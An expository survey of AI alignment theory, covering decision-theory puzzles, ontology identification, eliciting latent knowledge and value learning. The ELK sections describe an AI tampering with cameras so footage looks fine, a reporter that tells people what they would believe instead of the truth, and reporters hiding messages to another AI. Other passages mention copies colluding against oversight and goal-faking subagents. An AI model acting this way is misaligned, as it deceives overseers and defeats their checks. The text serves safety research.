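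The universe is a program that returns 10 if the agent takes the ten and 5 if it takes the five. The agent knows this program and its own. It spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five I get *x*, and if I take the ten I get *y*". If it proves one in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the five; otherwise it takes the ten. Let P be the statement "if I take the five I get $5, and if I take the ten I get $0".

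1. Suppose that P has a proof short enough for the agent to find.
2. The agent finds it, sees that 5 is more than 0, and takes the five.
3. It receives $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. It does not take the ten. In formal logic, an "if" statement with a false condition is true, so "if I take the ten I get $0" is true as well.
5. P is therefore true if it is provable, and the agent's logic can prove this by going through the steps above.
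6. By Löb's theorem, a statement that provably follows from its own provability is provable. So P is provable.
7. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the five.

The agent has not proved anything false. The claim that it would have got nothing by taking the ten is false, but the logical "if" doesn't express that claim. More thinking doesn't help, since the agent makes the mistake only after a long search.

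The usual fixes leave the problem in another form. Having the agent act on the shortest proof it finds works here because the universe is so simple, but when the universe is harder to predict, the misleading proof can be the shorter one. Making the agent slightly unsure of its action avoids the division by zero. But if the agent would go right instead of left only after a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, it will associate going right with being damaged.

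A more promising fix is to make the agent occasionally act at random, so that it learns from experience what each action leads to. In Demski and Garrabrant's counterexample, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A random theft might succeed, because the interviewer couldn't have predicted it. The agent would learn from this that stealing works, but an agent with a policy of stealing would never get the job.

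### Updateless and functional decision theory

An agent following Wei Dai's *updateless decision theory* (UDT), from 2009, does whatever it would have committed to before it learned anything about its situation. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with a card game. Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability *p* that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars. If she draws a low card, she is tempted to show it and lose nothing. But if she always does that, Bob can infer that any hidden card is high, so she loses a dollar whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents every time. A UDT agent therefore keeps a low card hidden even after seeing it.

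Dai's other idea was that the agent should regard itself as choosing the output of an algorithm wherever that algorithm runs, which leads it to cooperate with its copy. Soares and Fallenstein describe a version that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and adopts the first policy it can prove leads to the outcome it is considering. This solves the five-and-ten problem. The agent considers the $10 outcome first and proves that taking the ten leads to it. It can't prove that it won't take the five. If it could, it could also prove that taking the five leads to $10, and might take the five because of that proof. It would then have done something it had proved it wouldn't do, which is possible only if arithmetic is inconsistent.

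The procedure still fails for other programs. If a program always prints "Low", the procedure may select "Medium" as the program's best option, because anything follows from the false assumption that the program prints something else.

The main objection to UDT is that the agent's earlier self would have to foresee every possible situation. Its defenders can reply that UDT is an ideal that nobody has to run. That is a fair defence of the endless proof search, but it works less well for foresight. An embedded agent has to think of new possibilities as it goes along, and an ideal that leaves this out is an ideal for an agent that stands outside its world.

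*Functional decision theory* (FDT) is a close relative that MIRI put forward as a rival to the philosophers' theories. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) say an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. Their main test was *Newcomb's problem*. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has put $1 million in the closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box. CDT agents take both boxes, because their choice can't change what is already in the closed one, and collect $11,000 on average. FDT agents take only the closed box and average $990,000.

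EDT agents also take one box, but Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish EDT from FDT with a hypothetical case in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. An EDT agent gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. An FDT agent smokes because the lesion, unlike the predictor in Newcomb's problem, doesn't contain a model of the agent's decision.

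In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz published the objections he had raised when he refereed the paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it. Suppose someone is blackmailing you and you can escape ruin with a single payment of $1. Under FDT you should refuse, because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz finds this insane, since you are already being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, an informal note on why academic decision theorists and the online rationality community disagreed, was also largely negative.

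Yudkowsky and Soares had replied to a similar complaint, that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people, by saying that it rewards an action anyone can take, not a way of thinking. This doesn't settle the dispute, because the two sides measure success differently. FDT's supporters count what a type of agent earns across all the situations it might face, while Schwarz counts what an agent can still get in the situation it is actually in. He admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

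He also suggests getting an agent to cooperate with its copy by making it care about the copy. Two prisoners get one year each if both stay silent and five each if both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets ten years. Consider a prisoner who minds both sentences equally. If the other prisoner stays silent, their sentences total two years if she stays silent and ten if she confesses. If the other confesses, the total is ten years whatever she does. She therefore has no reason to confess, even if she reasons with CDT.

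Schwarz's most damaging objection is that FDT requires the agent to suppose that a mathematical function has an output it doesn't have, and Yudkowsky and Soares give no method for working out what would follow. This was the problem of logical counterfactuals from 2014. FDT specifies how an agent should use a solution to that problem but doesn't provide one.

### Programs that read each other's code

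MIRI's researchers made more progress with agents that can inspect each other. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied programs that receive each other's source code before choosing whether to cooperate. Earlier researchers had found a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so it defects against a version of itself written in another programming language.

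The 2014 paper's *FairBot* cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of Löb's theorem, the same theorem that costs the agent $5 in the five-and-ten problem. A proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate, so by the theorem such a proof exists, and they find it. No opponent can exploit FairBot as long as its logic is sound, but it also cooperates with programs that cooperate with everyone, where defecting would earn more. *PrudentBot* corrects this by also requiring a proof that the opponent defects against programs that always defect.

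The result assumes that agents exchange perfect copies of their code and have unlimited time for proofs, which is not true of real agents. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) removes the second assumption with a version of the theorem for agents that search only proofs up to a certain length, but the first remains. Barasz and colleagues wrote that their results did not yet imply that intelligent agents would cooperate. They also found no useful sense in which any such program is the best one, because some opponent can always punish a program for an arbitrary feature of its behaviour. Their result is still used in game theory, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) repeats the FairBot proof for research on teams of agents.

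### Four headings for old problems

Most of the problems under the four 2018 headings were already familiar, and all six items on Demski and Garrabrant's reading list for decision theory date from 2009 to 2017. Their contribution was to trace all four groups of problems to a common cause, which is that Emmy, their example agent, is part of her world. She can't treat the world as a function of her choices (decision theory) or fit a full model of it in her head (embedded world-models). She can change herself or build something smarter (robust delegation), and her own parts can work against her (subsystem alignment).

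Subsystem alignment was the only new main heading. Demski and Garrabrant warned that any powerful search through a space rich enough to contain agents may find an agent with its own goals. Such an agent has reason to appear to share the searcher's goals. Training a neural network is such a search, so this heading fits current systems better than the other three.

The regrouping mostly renamed the older problems. It solved none of them, but it made them easier to explain and clarified why they mattered. Demski and Garrabrant took the five-and-ten problem as a sign that nobody understands what making a decision consists of, even in the easiest case. They wrote that they were not worried that intelligent machines would have trouble working out their own actions.

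*Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) found that the field had never agreed on how work on such designs would make AI safer. Some defenders expected only useful by-products. Others hoped to become less confused about agency, to build a safe agent from first principles, or to predict how any agent would behave. The last aim is far more demanding than the others, and a result that helped with one aim might not help with the rest. Rice and Manheim also noted that no academic discipline had taken up the work or fully evaluated it.

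### Do trained systems need a decision theory?

The five-and-ten problem depends on an agent that acts on formal proofs. A person offered $5 or $10 takes the $10 without any theory of counterfactuals, and so does a chatbot. Training can teach a language model to choose sensibly without anyone writing it a rule for judging hypothetical actions, which is a good reason not to expect trained models to have this problem.

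This argument is weaker when other agents predict or resemble the model, because the model still has to respond to them. Companies run many copies of the same model at once. Developers also test models and use the results to decide how far to trust them, which puts the developers roughly in the position of Newcomb's predictor. In such cases, training by trial and error can teach a model the wrong lesson, as it did with the security guard.

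A capable system would not necessarily correct its own way of deciding. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a CDT agent that can rewrite itself. Shortly before being copied, it would rewrite itself to cooperate with the copy, because the copy would inherit the change. After being copied, it would see no reason to make that change, because its choice could no longer affect the copy's. Anyone who already had its original code could still exploit it.

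*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), by a large Google team, has since made copies a central case. It describes agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent can learn that others resemble it, for instance because they are instances of one base model, and then treats its own choice as evidence about theirs. It therefore cooperates with its twin without reading the twin's code. The team proved that if the agents' hypotheses include the true world, their behaviour approaches a new kind of equilibrium in which such cooperation can be stable. They used reflective oracles to construct ideal agents that meet this condition. These agents reason much as EDT agents do, so the old objections to EDT, such as the letter about the scandal, apply to them too.

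In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues asked models from several companies about Newcomb-like problems. Some questions had agreed answers, while decision theorists disagree about others. Opinions varied a lot between models, and those that did better on the questions with agreed answers leaned more towards EDT on the disputed ones. The models' developers probably did not choose these leanings.

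It isn't obvious which leanings developers should want. They would welcome cooperation between copies that share work on a project, but much less so if one copy's job was to report the other's mistakes. To encourage the first kind of cooperation and prevent the second, developers need to know how models reason about their copies, whether or not anyone completes the general theory.

The 2014 problems still apply, because they arise for any agent that is part of its world. Naturalized induction is partly solved for ideal agents with unlimited computing power, and a few people are still working on the rest. For example, *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) treats the agent as a computation that its environment carries out. Researchers in multi-agent learning have taken over the question of how copies of an agent should treat one another.

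Work on logical counterfactuals has stalled. In 2015 Soares and Fallenstein wondered whether a satisfactory theory was possible, and Demski and Garrabrant's 2018 survey still listed the problem as open. New researchers have mostly chosen other problems. *My research agenda in agent foundations*, by an independent researcher who started in 2022, leaves out functional decision theory because MIRI had covered it comparatively well and the researcher had never been very interested in it. But the most basic question, what it means to say that a program could have done something else, still has no accepted answer.

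## Finding human concepts in a machine's world-model

An agent that makes good decisions still needs a goal that refers to something in the world. In the 2014 picture, the goal is a utility function over states of the world, but the agent learns its own world-model, which may not describe the world in its designers' terms. Soares and Fallenstein illustrated the difficulty by imagining an agent scored on how much diamond its environment contains after it acts. They deliberately chose a simple goal, since diamond is just carbon atoms in a particular arrangement, while nobody can define "flourishing humans" exactly.

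The definition can't be used until somebody finds the carbon atoms in the agent's model. In the agenda's idealised setting, a world-model is a program that reproduces what the agent observes, and no part of it is labelled "atom". A program that simulates atomic physics does represent atoms somewhere, but one that simulates quantum physics may contain nothing that corresponds neatly to an atom.

Soares and Fallenstein called this problem *ontology identification*. An ontology is the set of things a model uses to describe the world. They asked how to find a goal's ontology inside a given world-model, and which kinds of world-model make that possible. Designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's observations, as AIXI's designer did with its reward. But an agent whose goal is for its camera to show diamonds can achieve it by putting a photograph of diamonds in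 front of the camera.

### Carrying a goal into a new model

Three years before the agenda, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), written at the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, examined an agent that replaces its model partway through its life. The agent has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it works out from the movement of atoms. When it adopts a quantum model without clearly defined atoms, its goal no longer has a definite meaning, and it can't plan until the goal is redefined. De Blanc called this an *ontological crisis*.

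An agent can never have such a crisis if its designers write all of its possible hypotheses in one fixed vocabulary. If that vocabulary were classical physics and the agent saw evidence for quantum physics, it would either clumsily approximate it in classical terms or become worse at predicting, and its goal would apply as before. The crisis can arise in agents that can acquire new concepts, including any that learn their concepts from data.

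De Blanc proposed translating each state of the new model into states of the old one, then applying the old utility function:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U_old(t), summed over all states t of the old model

Here φ(t | s) is the probability that state *s* of the new model corresponds to state *t* of the old one. The translation depends only on how the two models behave, not on the names of their states. If the translation is good, translating a new state into the old model, predicting the effect of an action there and translating the result back should give the same prediction as the new model. The same should hold with the models swapped, and both models should predict the same sensor readings. De Blanc's program searched for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that minimized the total mismatch.

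He tested it on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can tell only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the new ends with the old ends, the new second position with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle position almost evenly between the old second and third. The agent should therefore still go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

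The corridor is an easy case because the goal refers to a place that both models have. If the agent had instead valued the old second position at 10 and the old third at 0, the formula would give the new middle position a value of about 5, but nothing in either model shows that the agent's designers would agree. De Blanc described his method as ad hoc, defined it only for models with finitely many states, and noted that the calculation becomes impractical for large models. He hoped others would take the question further, for instance by studying how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes.

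### Two reporters for one diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), the best-known later work on the problem, also uses an example about a diamond. It describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, full of sensors and machinery, in which an AI protects the diamond from thieves. The AI contains a *predictor*, a model trained to take recent footage from a camera in the vault and a possible sequence of actions, and predict what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted footage they would approve of.

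Some of these actions will be too complicated for anyone to follow. One sequence might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted footage would look perfect. Yet the predictor must have represented the tampering somehow to work out what the camera would show afterwards. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK, is the problem of getting a trained model to report such facts. More cameras might help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to depend on always having more sensors than a capable system could fool.

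An obvious approach is to train a *reporter*, an extra output attached to the predictor's internal computation that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train it on situations simple enough for them to be sure of the right answers, and hope it will also answer honestly in complicated ones.

Training could produce at least two different reporters. To describe them, Christiano and colleagues assumed that both the predictor and people reason with networks of linked variables. A person might have one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country". The predictor might have a separate variable for what is at each point in space. The *direct translator* searches those points for the diamond and converts its position into the person's terms. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted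 footage to work out what a person who saw them would believe, and reports that.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Answer available for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind an undetectable fake image | Diamond | No | Yes | None that people can trust |

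The two reporters give the same answers in every case that people can label, so they get the same score in training. If the people make mistakes, the human simulator scores better, because it copies the mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues looked for a solution through a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a situation where it would fail. In one round, a person secretly plans the tampering and supplies the labels, so the labels contain information an observer would miss. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses a person could think of. The planner exploits number 9, while an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and suspects nothing. Training would now penalize a reporter that imitates this observer. But it could instead produce a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred, and that reporter would still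 miss an attack that relied on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

Another idea was to penalise complicated reporters, since a simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning while a translator needs only a kind of dictionary. This works if the predictor is small. But as the predictor grows, the dictionary grows with it while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so the simulator eventually becomes simpler than the translator.

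A cleverer penalty would apply to reporters that use the late stages of the predictor's computation. The predictor has to compute that the diamond is gone before it can compute what the footage will show, so an honest reporter could stop earlier. This fails if a careful thief disables the camera first and then steals the diamond only if nobody will ever notice. Once the camera is disabled, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the theft may or may not happen. A reporter can then stop sooner than an honest one by answering "safe" as soon as it establishes either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so.

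Christiano and colleagues say De Blanc's proposal fails in a similar way. They also could not say how much of ELK would remain once someone had found the right translation between two networks of variables. Finding that translation, which they called ontology identification, might be half of the remaining difficulty or a twentieth.

### A contest with no winner

At the start of 2022 the public could act as the builder. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for training strategies that could handle all the counterexamples published so far. The center's *ELK prize results* lists 197 proposals, of which 32 won prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 received honourable mentions worth $1,000 each. The awards totalled $274,000, and the average prize, excluding honourable mentions, was about $7,800.

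The prizes were for proposals that got past the known counterexamples, and the organisers found new counterexamples to the main families of winning entries. One family would require the reporter's answers to change gradually when the world changes gradually. Suppose a thief puts up a screen showing fake footage, and does it faster in each version of the theft, until the screen goes up between two frames of the video. A direct translator gives much the same answer in every version, while a human simulator switches abruptly from "stolen" to "safe" once the screen goes up too fast to see. Training could penalise that switch, but this requires knowing which of the predictor's internal states describe similar situations. If the predictor stores its information as sentences, for example, two sentences that differ only by the word "not" can describe very different situations.

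The most popular family of proposals would reward a reporter for being useful to another AI, on the theory that true answers are more useful than a person's guesses. The reporter could cheat by hiding messages in answers that nobody can check. For example, it could describe events on the far side of the Moon in whatever way best conveyed information to the other AI.

The Alignment Research Center was pleased with the quality of the entries but had already considered most of the approaches. Many people independently arrived at the same ideas, all with similar flaws, which suggests that the problem is hard for reasons other than a lack of attention. The counterexamples describe situations that could arise, but none shows that a real network would behave badly. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work in all of these situations. They thought that an ordinary mixture of precautions,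 such as training many different reporters and stopping if any one of them reports tampering, might well be enough in practice for straightforward cases.

In 2021, the Alignment Research Center's favourite approach to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) was to examine why a reporter's answers are consistent. A translator's answers are consistent because the predictor's picture of the world is, whereas a simulator needs extra computation to make its answers consistent. The Center admitted that it had no good account of what such a reason is, which probably explains why it later described formalising the presumption of independence as central to its approach to ELK. Its work on heuristic arguments, which continued the study of logical uncertainty, was therefore also meant to help with ontology identification.

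### Whether learners arrive at the same concepts

John Wentworth, an independent researcher, hoped the translation would be easy because the structure of the world would lead people and machines to similar concepts. His *natural abstraction hypothesis* of 2021 is that only a small amount of information about most physical systems matters to anything far away from them, that people's everyday concepts summarise this information, and that many kinds of learner will arrive at roughly the same summaries.

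A gear contains many jiggling atoms, but only its angle of rotation matters to the rest of the gearbox. Similarly, slight uncertainty about how balls are bouncing around in a box soon makes their positions unpredictable, but their number and total energy stay the same. Any learner that wants to predict such systems has good reason to keep track of the angle and the energy. If diamonds are like this, a capable AI will have a concept of diamond whether or not anyone gives it one.

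Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved a version of the claim that learners converge. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's variable accounts for everything the two observations have in common. Alice's variable is guaranteed to be one that can be worked out from Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if it can also be worked out from either observation alone.

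Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Measuring either of two widely separated portions of the gas reveals the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one portion reveal nothing more about the other. Any hidden variable Bob uses to explain why the two portions are alike must therefore contain the temperature. A weaker condition on Alice's variable would not guarantee this. Bob might use the complete state of either portion as his hidden variable, so Alice's variable has to be recoverable from each of them.

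This is encouraging for de Blanc's agent, whose goal was also about temperature. Its old concept should still be recoverable after it switches to quantum physics, even if the new model never mentions atoms. Wentworth and Lorell had such cases in mind, since one of their opening questions was when scientific concepts carry over to new theories. However, the theorem requires the two models to make the same predictions about the observations in question, and agents usually change models because the new one predicts something better. The guarantee therefore covers only the parts of the world the agent already understood.

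The theorem also guarantees only that a translation exists and doesn't limit how complicated it may be, which was the difficulty with ELK. Some sets of observations have no natural variable to find. A concept like "tree" depends mostly on trees, but "justice" may depend as much on human instincts and history as on the things it describes, and an AI has less reason to reproduce those instincts and that history.

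In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) wrote out formal proofs of several of Wentworth's earlier results and criticised the programme's progress, methods and relevance to alignment. The programme has remained small. *Natural abstractions*, an entry on a website that surveys alignment research, estimates that between one and ten people work on it full-time.

### What researchers found inside networks

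Researchers can partly test whether separate networks learn similar concepts. A network represents a word or picture as a long list of numbers, and researchers can check whether things that are close together in one network's representation are also close together in another's. Ramidi and Scharp (2026) reviewed such studies in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*. In one, researchers matched an image model's categories with a language model's by comparing only the distances within each model, without telling the program which picture went with which word. On a small test with ten categories, the best runs matched all ten. A larger-scale version correctly classified 51.1 per cent of the images in a standard collection, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

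Other studies compared models with people. One team collected 4.7 million judgements from people and two AI models about which of several objects was the odd one out, and found that similar underlying dimensions explained both sets of judgements. Brain recordings gave much weaker results. When people listened to stories, the correlation between their brain responses and the representations of the better of two language models was only about 0.09.

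Ramidi and Scharp accept that there is a shared structure but doubt some researchers' claim that it reveals how reality is fundamentally organised. It might come from the training algorithms, from the way human brains process information, or from the fact that all the data were collected on Earth. For alignment, whether the similarity lasts matters more than where it comes from. Networks that learn from human writing and photographs could share human concepts while these are the best way to predict the data, then drop them on reaching a level of capability at which other concepts work better. Concepts could also be similar on average while the one that a goal depends on is seriously mismatched.

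Another line of work looked for particular concepts. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* presents the ELK problem as a practical question about what trained models encode, and points out that the usual method is some form of asking the model. An early alternative came from Collin Burns and colleagues in 2022, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They turned each question into a pair of statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no", and recorded the model's internal activity on both. They then trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads this activity, without giving it any correct answers. It only had to keep the following score low:

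score = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The first part is zero when the probabilities of the two statements add up to 1, and the second penalizes the probe for giving both statements probabilities near 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.25. Across six language models and ten sets of questions, the probe's answers were on average about four percentage points more accurate than the models' own. The probe remained accurate when the prompts led a model to answer wrongly.

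A year later, in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved that the score doesn't single out truth, because a probe can score equally well by tracking an arbitrary, unrelated feature. When they added irrelevant words to the prompts at random, the probe could end up detecting those words. When the prompts included the opinion of a fictional character called Alice, it could end up reporting her opinion. Even without a clever thief, a probe on a real network could therefore behave like a small-scale version of the human simulator.

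Many interpretability researchers then turned to *sparse autoencoders*, which represent a network's activity as a combination of a few "features" from a very large dictionary. In 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of features from one of its Claude models, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge that responded to the bridge's name in several languages and to pictures of it. The following year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team used such features to detect harmful requests, found that they did worse than a simple probe trained on the network's raw activity, and made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Even if the features are real, they may be an incomplete or badly divided list of what the network represents.

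How much any such tool can find depends on how a network stores its concepts. Christiano and colleagues agreed in 2021 that ELK would be fairly simple if one neuron represented whether the diamond was in the room. Researchers would still have to rule out that it was the neuron for "a person thinks the diamond is in the room", perhaps by checking how it connected to other neurons. Christiano's group was more worried about concepts that correspond to no neuron or short combination of neurons, because a reporter could then easily make up the structure that researchers were looking for.

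### The half that nobody carried forward

Finding a concept in a network locates it only in that network's current weights. The next model will have different weights, so somebody will have to find the concept again. In practice this hardly matters, because companies don't carry a goal over from one model to the next. They train each new model with human feedback, so the continuity comes from the people giving the feedback. This works as long as those people can recognise what they want in the new model's behaviour.

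De Blanc's agent had nobody to ask, and its old concept might not exist in its new model. Christiano and colleagues give the example of miasma, or bad air, which people once blamed for infectious disease. If ten guests fall ill with a virus after a party, an AI that knows about viruses might reasonably translate this as "there was miasma", but it should not do so if they were poisoned. To extend their example, suppose someone had ordered the AI to rid a city of miasma. It might air the houses, as the person meant, or clean the water, which would serve the person's underlying purpose of preventing disease. Studying the AI's neurons would not show which it ought to do. That depends on what people would want if they understood more, which makes it partly a problem of learning human values.

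Christiano and colleagues deliberately left such cases out. They considered only questions with an unambiguous answer, and described the problem of extending a goal to a new model as "in some sense the 'other half' of ontology identification". They argued that if an AI can keep people safe and tell them honestly whether they are safe, people can take their time deciding for themselves what they meant in the hard cases. This is plausible, but they acknowledged that it assumes that keeping people safe and reasonably happy is relatively easy and that AI systems will mostly wait for people to make up their minds.

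Work on locating human concepts in a learned model now continues as part of ELK and interpretability research. In describing ELK, Christiano and colleagues used the old term in roughly its old sense and credited MIRI's researchers with seeing the problem long before they did. A complete solution to ELK would also let a designer check whether an agent had really made diamond, at least in clear cases. Nobody has found such a solution, but far more people are working on the problem than in 2014.

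Researchers largely dropped the question of how a goal should survive a change of concepts. It was neglected rather than stalled, since de Blanc's paper had few successors and there is no long record of failed attempts. There is also an obvious next step, which is to extend Wentworth and Lorell's theorem to a new model that predicts better than the old one. The question still applies to deep learning, because networks revise their concepts whenever they learn, but it is easy to put off while developers can retrain a model whenever its idea of a goal stops matching theirs. An agent that kept learning through a long task, with nobody checking what its goal had come to mean, would face much the same crisis de Blanc described.

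## Writing down and learning human values

Even if an AI has a sound concept of human happiness and keeps it through every change of model, somebody still has to make that concept its goal, along with everything else people care about. Soares and Fallenstein called this part of their agenda "value specification". They imagined a superintelligent system built to cure cancer that steals resources, builds laboratories at nature's expense and kidnaps people to experiment on. Its makers had meant "cure cancer without doing anything bad", but nobody had given the system the shared human knowledge that the second half of that goal depends on.

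### What the 2014 agenda asked for

Soares and Fallenstein thought it "implausible if not impossible" to write out people's full intentions for a machine, even for simple tasks, so they wanted the machine to learn them. In *inductive value learning*, a system learns from labelled examples to tell good outcomes from bad ones. Labels attached to parts of the system's world-model may lose their meaning when the model changes. If the labels are attached to observations instead, the system first has to work out which things in the world they refer to.

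Even well-labeled training data can be ambiguous. A training set might mark many scenes of happy people as good and many scenes of suffering people as bad. The simplest rule that fits may be that human-shaped things with happy faces are good, and a system that learned this rule might fill the world with cheerful mechanical dolls. *Ambiguity identification* was the problem of getting a system to notice such ambiguities and ask about them. The system should ask whether the human-shaped things have to be human, but it needn't ask whether the scene has to have a breeze, and it must already understand something about people to know which question matters.

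Soares and Fallenstein therefore wanted the system to model its operators and extract their preferences from that model, an approach they called *operator modelling*. The model had to be able to become arbitrarily accurate and to represent the operators as part of the world.

But operators don't always know what they ought to want. *Normative uncertainty* is uncertainty about moral claims, including which moral theory is right. Bostrom had suggested that a system could work out what its operators would conclude if they had more information and more time to think. Soares and Fallenstein considered normative uncertainty mostly a philosophical problem and didn't list it as a technical one.

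### Working back from behaviour to values

Operator modelling had a technical starting point in *inverse reinforcement learning*, for which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms in 2000. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a lot of reward under a given reward function. The inverse method looks for a reward function that explains somebody's observed behaviour, meaning one under which no other behaviour would have scored higher. If a driver regularly takes a longer road to avoid a steep hill, the algorithm might infer that she dislikes hills more than delay.

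Ng and Russell saw that many reward functions pass this test. One that scores every outcome zero always passes, because no behaviour can then score higher than any other. They therefore preferred reward functions under which the observed behaviour scores much higher than the alternatives.

A harder problem is that people make mistakes. A smoker who is trying to quit and lights a cigarette has not shown that she values smoking above her health. To learn her values, an algorithm also needs a *planner*, which is an account of how she turns what she wants into what she does, errors included. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann asked whether an algorithm could learn both together, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They wrote a person's behaviour π as the result of applying a planner *p* to a reward function *R*:

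π = p(R)

An observer sees only the policy π. Suppose *R* gives tea a score of 3 and coffee a score of 1. A perfect planner picks the higher score, so it picks tea. If the signs are reversed, so that tea scores −3 and coffee −1, a planner that always picks the lowest score also picks tea. The two planners match in every situation, because whatever maximises *R* minimises −*R*. An observer therefore can't tell, however long they watch, whether a woman is choosing what she most wants or what she most hates. If she really prefers tea, a machine that settled on the second explanation and tried to help her would bring coffee, and in more serious matters it would bring about whatever she most wanted to avoid.

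Armstrong and Mindermann proved that preferring simpler explanations, as Solomonoff did for predictions, doesn't rule out the perverse one. Two minus signs turn the sensible explanation into the perverse one, so a program describing the perverse explanation is hardly longer. Another absurd explanation is that the person wants nothing and has a planner that produces her behaviour whatever the reward. This explanation is probably shorter than the true one, because the true one also has to record which of her actions were mistakes.

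Behaviour therefore reveals values only when combined with assumptions about how the two are related. One such assumption is that people who express regret have usually made a mistake. People rely on assumptions like this whenever they interpret one another, so the result doesn't mean that machines can't learn human values. Armstrong later wrote a research agenda for combining a person's preferences into a utility function. The Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* describes the approach as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI does most of the inferring, but people have to supply the right assumptions and definitions.

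### Learning as a game for two players

In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the person acts as if nobody were watching. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley, including Russell, dropped this restriction. It describes a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on both players' actions and on a quantity θ that stands for the person's preferences. Only the person knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the person act.

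In one of their examples, the players make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The person moves first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Take a person with θ = 0.49, who likes staples very slightly better:

| Person makes | Value | Robot concludes that the person | Robot makes | Value | Total |
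|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | prefers staples | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1 | hardly minds which | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

A person who ignored the robot would make two staples and mislead it. They do better to give up 0.02 on the first move to show the robot that their preference is weak. Nobody has to program in teaching or asking questions, because both follow from the mathematics. The same group later used a related game to argue that a robot unsure of its goal would let people switch it off, which is an argument about corrigibility.

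Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies to the game. The robot can infer the person's preferences from their move only if it already knows how people with different preferences would play, which amounts to knowing the planner. The possibilities it considers must also include the person's true preferences. These are reasonable assumptions when the choice is between paperclips and staples, but nobody has a list of everything a person might value.

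### Comparisons and written principles

AI companies took up a cruder method. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot to do a backflip by having a person compare pairs of short video clips. It took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of the person's time. Nobody had to demonstrate a backflip with the robot's joints or write a formula for one. RLHF grew out of this work, and its reward models usually rest on a simple assumption about the people who compare the answers:

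P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. If A scores one point higher than B, people should prefer it 73 per cent of the time, and 95 per cent of the time if it scores three points higher. This formula is a planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. It excludes the perverse explanation by assuming that people tend to pick what they value, with random mistakes that become rarer as the difference in scores grows.

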